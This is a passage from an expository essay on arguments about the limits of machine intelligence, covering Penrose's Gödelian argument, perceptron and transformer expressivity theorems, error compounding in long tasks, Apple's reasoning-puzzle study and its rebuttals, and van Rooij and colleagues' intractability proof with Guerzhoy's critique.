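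In 2018 the logician Peter Koellner published the most thorough examination of these arguments, translating them into formal theories of truth and of what an ideal mathematician could know. In one such theory he proved Gödel's statement that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are beyond the mind, but neither half of the statement can be proved or disproved in that theory. Penrose's second argument needs a stronger notion of truth, one that applies to statements that themselves mention truth. Used carelessly, such a notion leads to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Koellner formulated the argument in a theory that handles the notion consistently and found that it failed there. Nobody has produced a formalisation of the argument that has persuaded logicians in general, though a defender can always say that a better one is possible.

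Penrose's best reply is that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but these are correctable, and what matters is the body of results that mathematicians regard as unassailable after careful checking. He adds that if a sound but unknowable procedure lay behind those results, evolution would have had to equip our ancestors with a flawless method for advanced mathematics long before anyone had a use for it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that human mathematics comes from a perfect but hidden program. Most mechanists, however, think the brain runs a fallible, general-purpose process that is good at noticing its own errors. There is some historical support for this view. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

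### What could count as evidence

The logical arguments don't settle the matter, so a natural next step is to look for a test. In 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published a chess position supposed to reveal the difference between human understanding and computation. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but the queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can therefore draw by leaving the wall alone and moving the king between light squares. Good players see this quickly, while chess programs of the time scored the position as an easy win for Black.

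The position was offered as evidence that people can do something no program can, but it exposed only a weakness in how those programs performed. Chess is a finite game, so a program exists that evaluates every position correctly, and a programmer could add a routine for recognising blocked positions like this one.

Other behavioural tests have the same problem, however hard the questions are. Suppose a person correctly answers a million questions about which programs halt. A computer could give the same answers from a lookup table. Somebody would have to know the answers to write the table, but it would still be a program. Any finite record of answers is therefore compatible with computation. The uncomputability of the halting problem concerns an infinite set of questions, and nobody will ever observe a person answering all of them.

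It would certainly be strange if a person kept answering new questions correctly. Their success would count against any particular program proposed as a model of them, and it should raise our credence, at least a little, that no program was behind the answers. But even if the table is dismissed as cheating, a program that nobody had thought of would remain a possible explanation, and probably a better one than no program at all.

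The person's answers are also hard to mark. Examiners can confirm that a program halts by running it, perhaps for a very long time, but they need a proof to confirm that it runs forever. If that proof is in a formal system they accept, a computer could in principle have found it by going through all possible proofs in order of length. So whenever the examiners can confirm an answer, a machine could have reached it too. The Busy Beaver project is the closest thing to a real trial of this kind, and its results seem to come from hard work and good programming. People needed years to settle the last five-state machines, and Coq could check every argument they found.

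New theorems from AI systems don't refute Penrose, because a finite list of machine successes doesn't rule out a further truth that people can see and machines cannot.

Evidence for Penrose's view would therefore have to come from physics or neuroscience. It would have to refute what Fox calls the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a physical system can compute a function only if a Turing machine can. As far as anyone knows, the thesis is true. Quantum computers are no exception, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, although it may take exponentially longer. Penrose largely agrees that the thesis holds for known physics, so he thinks the brain must use physics we haven't discovered.

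Randomness would not be enough, because Claude Shannon and others proved in the 1950s that a fair coin gives a Turing machine no new functions to compute. Penrose needs a process whose outcomes are neither random nor the result of any algorithm. His candidate is the collapse of a quantum state, in which one definite outcome replaces several coexisting possibilities. He proposes that gravity causes the collapse after a time of roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational difference between the possibilities. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that such collapses happen in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons, and produce consciousness.

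The proposal has met serious objections but has not been refuted outright. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states in microtubules would break down at least ten billion times too fast to affect the firing of neurons. Hameroff and two colleagues replied that he had analysed a different model from theirs, and they calculated a time about ten million times longer than his, still well short of the roughly 25 milliseconds their theory requires. An experiment deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy later looked for the faint radiation that the simplest form of gravitational collapse should produce, and didn't find it. This counts against that form of the theory but not against Penrose's own, which he says produces no such radiation. In the proposal's favour, a 2024 study reported that rats took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic if they had first received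 a drug that stabilises microtubules. Hameroff's supporters reasonably welcomed this, but microtubules could matter to anaesthesia for purely chemical reasons.

None of these experiments tests whether the collapse is uncomputable, which the argument about mathematicians requires. It isn't obvious how any experiment could test this directly, because a lookup table can reproduce any finite set of measurements. To make an indirect case, physicists would need a theory that made successful predictions in other areas and whose equations had solutions that no computer could calculate. Neuroscientists would then need to show that the process affects what people think, for example by blocking it and finding that mathematical reasoning suffers while other abilities do not. Penrose has not yet written down such a theory. If somebody did, and it held up, engineers would presumably try to build a device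 that used the same process, which most people would call a machine even though it wouldn't be a computer in Turing's sense.

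## Proofs about particular designs, from perceptrons to transformers

Turing's theorem holds for every computer, but other proofs each cover a single design, such as a neural network with one layer or a language model that must answer immediately. The best-known example dates from 1969, and a more recent one concerns the networks inside today's language models.

### The perceptron

Suppose two cups stand side by side and somebody reads out two instructions, each either "swap" or "leave". The cups end up exchanged if exactly one instruction is "swap", since two swaps cancel out. If 1 stands for "swap" and 0 for "leave", this rule is the logical function *exclusive-or*.

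The perceptron is a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its most basic form it is one unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. With inputs x and y, weights a and b, and threshold t, it outputs 1 when ax + by ≥ t and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

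- For the inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so 0 < t.
- For 1 and 0 it must be 1, so a ≥ t.
- For 0 and 1 it must be 1, so b ≥ t.
- For 1 and 1 it must be 0, so a + b < t.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives a + b ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t > t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last inequality. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one that does.

A second layer solves the problem. Let one unit output 1 if x + y ≥ 1, and another output 1 if x + y ≥ 2. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is at least 1. It gets 0 − 0 for no swaps, 1 − 0 for one swap, and 1 − 1 for two. The same method works for a list of n instructions, where the cups end up exchanged if the number of swaps is odd. Whether a number is odd or even is called its parity. The first layer needs n units, which check for at least one swap, at least two, and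 so on. The final unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs, and the total is 1 if the number of swaps is odd and 0 if it is even.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied more elaborate networks, in which each of a set of detectors takes input from part of a black-and-white picture and one unit weighs the detectors' outputs. They proved that such a network can determine whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector takes input from every dot in the picture. They also proved that if each detector is limited to some fixed number of dots, no such network can determine whether a figure is connected once the picture is large enough.

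Nobody has overturned these theorems, but they don't cover networks with several layers of trainable units. Minsky and Papert only suspected that extending perceptrons to several layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this a research problem. Many readers still took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Guerzhoy distinguishes two readings of it. In the narrow reading, the book correctly shows that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions. In the broad reading, it claims that even perceptron-like systems with several layers cannot feasibly represent more complex functions at the sizes available.

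The broad claim had no proof. It may have been reasonable for the computers of 1969, but it was wrong as a forecast. Researchers at the time lacked a good way to train the inner layers, which is a problem of learning rather than representation. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train them. The limit on single-layer networks still holds, but researchers moved on to networks with more layers.

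### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Current language models use a design from 2017 called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes the result. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token.

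Within a layer, the computer processes all positions at once, which is why companies can train these models on so much text. It also means that a longer text makes the computation wider but not deeper, because the number of layers limits how many stages can follow one another.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem. They proved that a transformer which answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in this class if circuits built from simple logic gates can solve it under three conditions:

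- The gates may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input.
- The depth of the circuit, meaning the longest path from input to output, must be the same for inputs of every length.
- A single program with very little memory must be able to print the circuit for any given length. Without this condition, a circuit family could have answers to the halting problem built into its wiring.

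A majority gate is much like a perceptron, and the two-layer network for parity is essentially a circuit of such gates. TC⁰ is therefore roughly what perceptron networks with a fixed number of layers can compute.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline how proofs of this type work. The mathematician replaces each operation inside a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth. The hardest operation is averaging over all the positions, which requires gates that can count. Stacking the layers' circuits gives a deeper circuit, but its depth doesn't depend on the length of the text because the number of layers is fixed.

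The result depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to point to any position in the text. Earlier papers had proved that transformers with unlimited precision can compute anything a Turing machine can. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a fixed number of digits fall into a weaker class that cannot even take a majority vote. Real models use a fixed number of digits, but for texts of ordinary length the logarithmic assumption is probably the most realistic of the three.

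The theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that tracks two cups, because parity is in TC⁰. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, and each instruction can be any rearrangement, such as "swap the first and fourth" or "move every cup one place to the right". The order of the instructions makes no difference with two cups, so counting the swaps is enough, but it does matter with five, and nobody has found a way to replace the chain of rearrangements with a fixed number of counting stages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that this problem is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. If that conjecture is true, no transformer that answers in one pass can track five cups correctly through lists of every length.

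Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that would be out of reach, including solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Nearly every item on the list relies on an unproved assumption. The result for linear equations assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The result for logical formulas assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Complexity theorists generally believe both assumptions, but Kolaitis and Sengupta write that, as of August 2026, it remains open whether TC⁰ and P are the same class.

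The theorem assumes a conjecture, so if a transformer that answered at once tracked five cups through longer and longer lists without error, the theorem would still hold but the conjecture would look doubtful. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers this way, as a quick empirical test of conjectures in complexity theory. Such a test could only give a hint, because it must stop at some finite length.

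For models that people use, the theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and those may be very long. A network could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million instructions. If each round takes three layers, 60 layers are enough. A particular model could therefore be good at this task on any list that a person would type, and if it isn't, the reason is probably its training and not the theorem.

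Merrill and Sabharwal also conjecture that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If they are right, the parallelism that makes these models cheap to train also limits them to shallow computation. They say this could be an advantage if shallowness makes learning easier, but they have no evidence that it does.

### Why writing out the steps helps

The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. Most current models do this when they write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

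A transformer can track five cups as a person might, by writing down their order after each instruction. At each step, attention fetches the next instruction, the last thing written gives the current order, and the small network in a layer looks up the new order, as if in a table. The model then writes down the new order. Each step takes a fixed amount of work, however many instructions there are. Writing a token sends the last layer's result back to the first, so a 50-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 50,000 layers of work in sequence.

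Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved a general version of this. Any machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time can be simulated by a transformer that writes one step per symbol, plus one more for the answer. The five cups are such a machine, with 120 states. With more steps, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. It records what the machine changes at each step, and works out what is on the tape by looking back for the last change at that place. How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it may write for an input of length n:

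| Steps written | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ at most |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can |

The last row comes from other researchers' results, which Kolaitis and Sengupta survey. Even there, the halting problem remains unsolvable, because a Turing machine can't solve it either.

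These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, they don't show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses a slightly modified transformer. A polynomial number of steps is enough in theory, but they add that running a large model that many times would often be impractical.

So the limit on one-pass transformers still holds if the conjectures are true, but it has little bearing on a model that can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Citing the TC⁰ result as a limit on a current product is a mistake unless the product must answer without those steps.

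### Whether errors compound

Another worry is that one mistake in a long chain of steps can ruin everything after it. Yann LeCun has argued in lectures that this dooms models that produce text one token at a time. If each step has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that all n steps are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, this is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about 0.005% for 10,000.

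The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If either assumption fails, the result can be very different. Suppose 99 runs in 100 contain no errors, while in the remaining run a tenth of the steps are wrong because the model misinterpreted the task. The average error rate per step is still 0.001, but the chance of a flawless run is 99% rather than 37%. Or suppose errors are independent but the model corrects 99 out of every 100. The rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.00001, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error is again about 99%.

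The formula also assumes that any deviation makes the whole output wrong. This is true of a sequence of moves in which each depends on the one before, but not of an essay, where many different words would do, or of a mathematical proof in which the writer can abandon a bad line of reasoning and start again.

Measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete offer a partial test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's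 Claude Mythos Preview.

If each minute of human work counts as one step with a fixed risk of failure, these horizons imply a risk of about 18% per minute for GPT-4, 0.3% for GPT-5 and less than 0.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. The formula fits these results only if e has fallen by a factor of more than 200 in three years. Exponential decay shows that such models are doomed only if e stays roughly where it is, and it hasn't. We can't tell from the horizons whether newer models make fewer mistakes or repair more of them.

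These results give LeCun's argument some support. People can't leave a model unsupervised on a task it finishes only half the time. On the same assumptions, a model with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so these data don't justify extending the trend much beyond that point. Minutes of human work are also a crude substitute for steps, since some minutes contain a difficult decision and others only typing.

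### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported failures on long chains of steps that looked more abrupt than steadily compounding errors would produce. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers used puzzles instead of standard mathematics tests because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and check every move with a simulator.

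In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must change places by sliding or jumping forward. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks into a given arrangement.

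At each size the models had 25 attempts. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero:

| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ⁿ − 1 for n discs | From 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
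| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 for n pieces of each colour | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for 3 pairs | From 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Depends on the arrangement | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

The models also began to write less as they neared the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference, even though they only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop general reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity, and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

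A constant chance of error per move doesn't explain these results well, because the first mistake should then come at about the same point whatever the number of discs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs and failed before move 50 with 12. It could complete 31 moves of Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, yet made its first mistake in River Crossing after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. Random slips in choosing tokens were not the main cause of the failures, since DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, at 8 discs instead of 9, when they reran it with that randomness switched off.

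### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025) published a short rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days, and credits most of it to the language model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point is that Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve impossible River Crossing puzzles. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution.

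In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these sizes, explaining that the puzzle needs a boat for four from that point on. They replied that the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. This is true, but the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty here. A boat with four seats can take any number of pairs across by a simple routine in which two pairs go over and one comes back, but no such routine exists for three pairs and two seats.

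Lawsen's other main objection is that the longest answers exceed the models' output limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, a full solution for 15 discs takes about 330,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Failures at that size show nothing about reasoning, and the revised paper leaves out everything above 12 discs. But listing the moves for 8 discs takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that the models stop early by choice. His evidence is an informal replication by a Twitter user, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but not for the typical one at 8 discs, where the model made an illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves.

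Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and nearly all of the programs were correct. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models can express the method as a program, which is unsurprising because many textbooks include it. Shojaee and colleagues had asked whether the models could carry out the method, and they compare the use of programs to a student using software in an integration exam. Which of these abilities counts as "reasoning" is partly a matter of taste. But the same model fails with one kind of output and succeeds with another, and that matters for a claim about what machines can do.

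Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) replicated the tests more systematically in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models work through Tower of Hanoi in stages, which made answer length less of a problem, but the models still failed at around 8 discs. On River Crossing, however, models solved very large puzzles when tested only on solvable ones. The Hanoi result therefore looks real for the models of early 2025, but the River Crossing result is little evidence of a general ceiling.

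Apple's study found a performance limit, despite the phrase "fundamental barriers". The theorems about transformers don't predict a collapse at 8 discs or at any other size. They imply that a transformer that writes out enough steps could carry out the method perfectly, so the collapse reflects a weakness in what these particular models had learned.

### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 a system completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built it from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025).

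Their system, MAKER, has the model produce one move per call. Each call includes the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no record of earlier moves. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which becomes the starting point for the next call. For every move, the system collects several replies and accepts an answer once it has appeared three more times than any other. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more often wrong.

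Voting offsets the compounding of errors by making each move more reliable. If a single reply is right with probability p, and one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 replies. Without voting, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. If the system requires a lead of two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks would not require many more votes per move.

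This works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. If particular moves always caused errors, around ten or more should have failed both times, so the position alone does not determine the errors. But if errors were independent, the expected number would be only about 0.01, so the test was too small to detect weaker patterns. Some appeared in the full run when the system accepted long or badly formatted replies. More moves started with two wrong votes than independence would predict, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting, so discarding such replies was probably important.

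Whether MAKER broke the limit that Apple reported depends on which systems the claim covers. Shojaee and colleagues tested models that had to write the whole solution in one answer, and MAKER's result is not evidence about that case. If the claim covers any system built around a language model, including the harness, then MAKER refutes the claim that such systems must fail on long sequences of dependent steps. The help in MAKER's prompt is not enough to explain the difference, since the models Apple tested also failed when given the method. Unlike those models, the model in MAKER did not have to work from a long record of its own moves, and the system checked each move. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of discs grew.

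The system still relied on people to supply the strategy, decide what counted as one step and identify exactly what information the next step would need. That information is easy to identify in Tower of Hanoi, because the position of the discs contains everything that matters. In a legal case or a large software project, it is often unclear what the next worker needs to know. A wrong answer may also be more popular than the right one, in which case voting makes the result worse. Meyerson and colleagues describe automatically finding good ways to divide a task as an open problem. A fair test of whether their method generalises would be a long task that nobody has divided beforehand.

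## Arguments that a mind cannot be obtained from data

A person can accept that the mind is physical, or even that it is a computation, and still deny that anyone could obtain a machine version of it from data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning a human-like mind from examples of human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that no amount of time or data would be enough, because mathematics cannot capture the kind of system that produces a mind. Both works concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can deal with new problems of any kind, as a person can.

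### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer will ever have. Ingenia has perfect records of what people do and can freely use any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human cognition is a computation, so at least one program that behaves like a person exists. If producing such a program from data is infeasible even under these conditions, it should be infeasible for real engineers, who train on whatever they can collect from the internet.

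Each record pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and both are written as strings of 0s and 1s. The length of the situation string, n, measures how complicated the situation is. A distribution D fixes how often each pair occurs. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of things that people might do in situation s. Ingenia can draw as many records from D as time allows, and has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A that satisfies

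> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be one of these. If people might do 10 of 1,000 possible things, it is 1%. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which A has to beat random choice. It can be tiny, and it can shrink as situations get more complicated, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², A would need to be right 1.01% of the time instead of 1%. Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which can be small in the same sense.

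Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their main result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. AI-by-Learning is therefore intractable if even methods that make random choices can't solve all those problems quickly, a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

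### Telling perfect from hopeless

The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Somebody supplies examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, and sets a length limit k. They also promise that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program no longer than k predicts every label correctly.
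- No program of that length, fast or slow, is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to find out which. With strings of 10,000 bits and c = 1/2, the excess over one half is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the labels are practically coin tosses. Encryption gives an idea of why it is hard to distinguish perfect predictability from none at all. Suppose the labels come from a good cipher with a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but to anyone without the key, the labels look like coin tosses.

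The link between the two problems runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method M that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two behaviours and one is right, so blind choice succeeds half the time. Run M on these examples with K = k.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the program that does best.
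4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run of M will almost certainly produce a program that clearly beats one half. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can clearly beat one half.
5. The score of the best program therefore shows which case holds, and M has solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
6. Nobody can solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so M does not exist.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

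Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that people who call AGI inevitable are wrong, and that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind and will at best be a "decoy". They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning, perception and other broad abilities, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers could not learn a mind piece by piece. If learning the pieces and putting them together were both feasible, learning the whole would be feasible too, and they believe they have proved that it isn't.

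They expect readers to object that current systems are very impressive. They answer that real training always ends after a feasible time, so it can't have solved an infeasible problem, and the system must be making a vast number of errors somewhere. They say people overlook these errors because the tests are lax. Developers treat "better than last year's system" as if it meant "accurate", and some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models turned out to depend on how researchers had scored them.

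This could be a useful prediction, since it implies that careful tests will keep finding large differences between machines and people. But van Rooij and colleagues add that anyone who finds their AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". By that standard, any test a system passes is too weak. They name no result they would accept as evidence against their claim.

To apply the theorem in practice, van Rooij and colleagues also need to know the n at which the computation becomes infeasible. NP-hardness describes how the required computation grows with n, but doesn't give this threshold. They simply assume that situations of human complexity are beyond it.

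Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, warn psychologists that AI researchers have a history of mistaking the things they build for theories of cognition, or even for minds. They don't want the two fields to separate, and suggest that researchers use computation to study the scope and limits of models of the mind. Van Rooij told Radboud University, where she works, that "we can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code". That advice seems sensible whether or not the theorem is about people, because a system could imitate a person's answers very well and still arrive at them in a way that reveals nothing about how people do.

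### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) makes the most direct attack on the proof. He points out that D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. At step 2 above, M receives labelled strings that have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning how people behave without being able to crack ciphers, and then step 4 would fail.

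The proof does work if M has to succeed "regardless of the distribution", in the words of the original paper's appendix. But the theorem then shows only that nobody has a fast method for learning every function that is easy to compute. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

To show that something is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, every step still goes through, and the proof implies that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues trained a network to do it in 2012. A defender of the proof might say they were extremely lucky, so Guerzhoy offers a simpler task that the proof would also make intractable, which is learning whether a picture's average brightness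 is above or below the middle of the scale.

Another reason to doubt that the theorem is about people is its low pass mark, which van Rooij and colleagues chose to make their result stronger. Suppose the situations are remarks and the behaviours are all possible strings of 100 characters. Almost every such string is gibberish, so choosing at random almost never produces a sensible reply. If a person might say "I don't know" in reply to one remark in fifty, a program that always gives that answer is right 2% of the time, which is far better than chance. As long as that share doesn't fall too fast as the remarks get longer, the program solves AI-by-Learning for human conversation without any training. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the systems people build fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, but that can hardly be right for the real distribution of human behaviour.

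Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic problem intractable because problems of its general type are. Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is NP-hard in general, but easy when every clause has only two terms. He also rejects the claim that an engineer's real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Ingenia's task is easier in that it has perfect data, but harder in that it must handle every distribution, so nobody knows which task is harder overall.

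*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, gives an account that fits this objection, in which AI and other advances have brought most of the practical benefits once expected from a proof that P = NP, while ciphers remain unbreakable. If so, learning from data works well on many problems that are hard in the worst case but still fails on problems designed to have no visible pattern. Human behaviour could resemble either kind of problem, but the first seems more likely, because people learn to predict one another well enough to hold a conversation and don't learn to predict a good cipher at all.

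### Whether the proof can be repaired

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks somebody might still prove that it isn't, but he describes three obstacles to such a proof.

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of it, which nobody has. Requiring that a computer can sample the distribution quickly is far too weak, because plenty of behaviour that no person would produce also meets that requirement. One could try to show that human behaviour is varied enough to be almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy says such a result would be very interesting, but the paper doesn't contain it.

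Another approach would be to look for some part of human behaviour that can't be learned. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, including ciphers. If a spy encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a random key used once and kept secret, no training method will learn to predict the output. But this is only because the key is secret, and another person couldn't predict the output either. If the records include the key and the spy's working, the task may become easy. Many of the other algorithms people carry out probably exist as computer code, which could also be in the learner's data.

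Inductive bias, the tendency of every training method to favour some patterns over others, seems to be the hardest obstacle for a repaired proof to get around. A convolutional network, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, detects the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs very well. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method is better than any other across all possible problems, but for any particular computable problem a good method exists. The proof would therefore need to show that no feasible method has a bias that suits human behaviour. People may never find such a method, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof that they can't.

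This critique came out in 2026 in the same journal as van Rooij and colleagues' paper, and they don't appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is a social media post, cited by Guerzhoy, in which van Rooij implied that it matters that the distribution can be sampled quickly and isn't completely arbitrary. That restriction still allows ciphers, so Guerzhoy's objection still applies.

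Measurements could be more informative here than another proof. If human behaviour is intractable to learn, the data and computation needed to imitate it at a given quality should grow explosively as situations become more complicated. Researchers could measure how fast these requirements grow by testing systems on conversations or tasks of increasing complexity. Steady growth over a wide range would count against van Rooij and colleagues, though they could still say that explosive growth starts beyond the range tested.

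### Whether evolution solved the problem

Guerzhoy's argument about evolution also applies here. He argues that a physicalist who thinks human-level language is intractable to produce must either doubt P ≠ NP or believe that language arose by an exponentially unlikely accident. He allows that such an accident could have happened, because of a selection effect. Only creatures that can use language can wonder how it arose, so they would find themselves on a planet where it had arisen, however unlikely that was. He still thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be the better choice, since some computer scientists do doubt it.

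Van Rooij and colleagues have a fairly good defence against the objection that evolution produced human minds. Evolution did not solve AI-by-Learning, because there were no records of human behaviour to learn from and human behaviour was not a target; a different sort of intelligent creature would have done just as well. Evolution also had a planet and billions of years, which no laboratory has.

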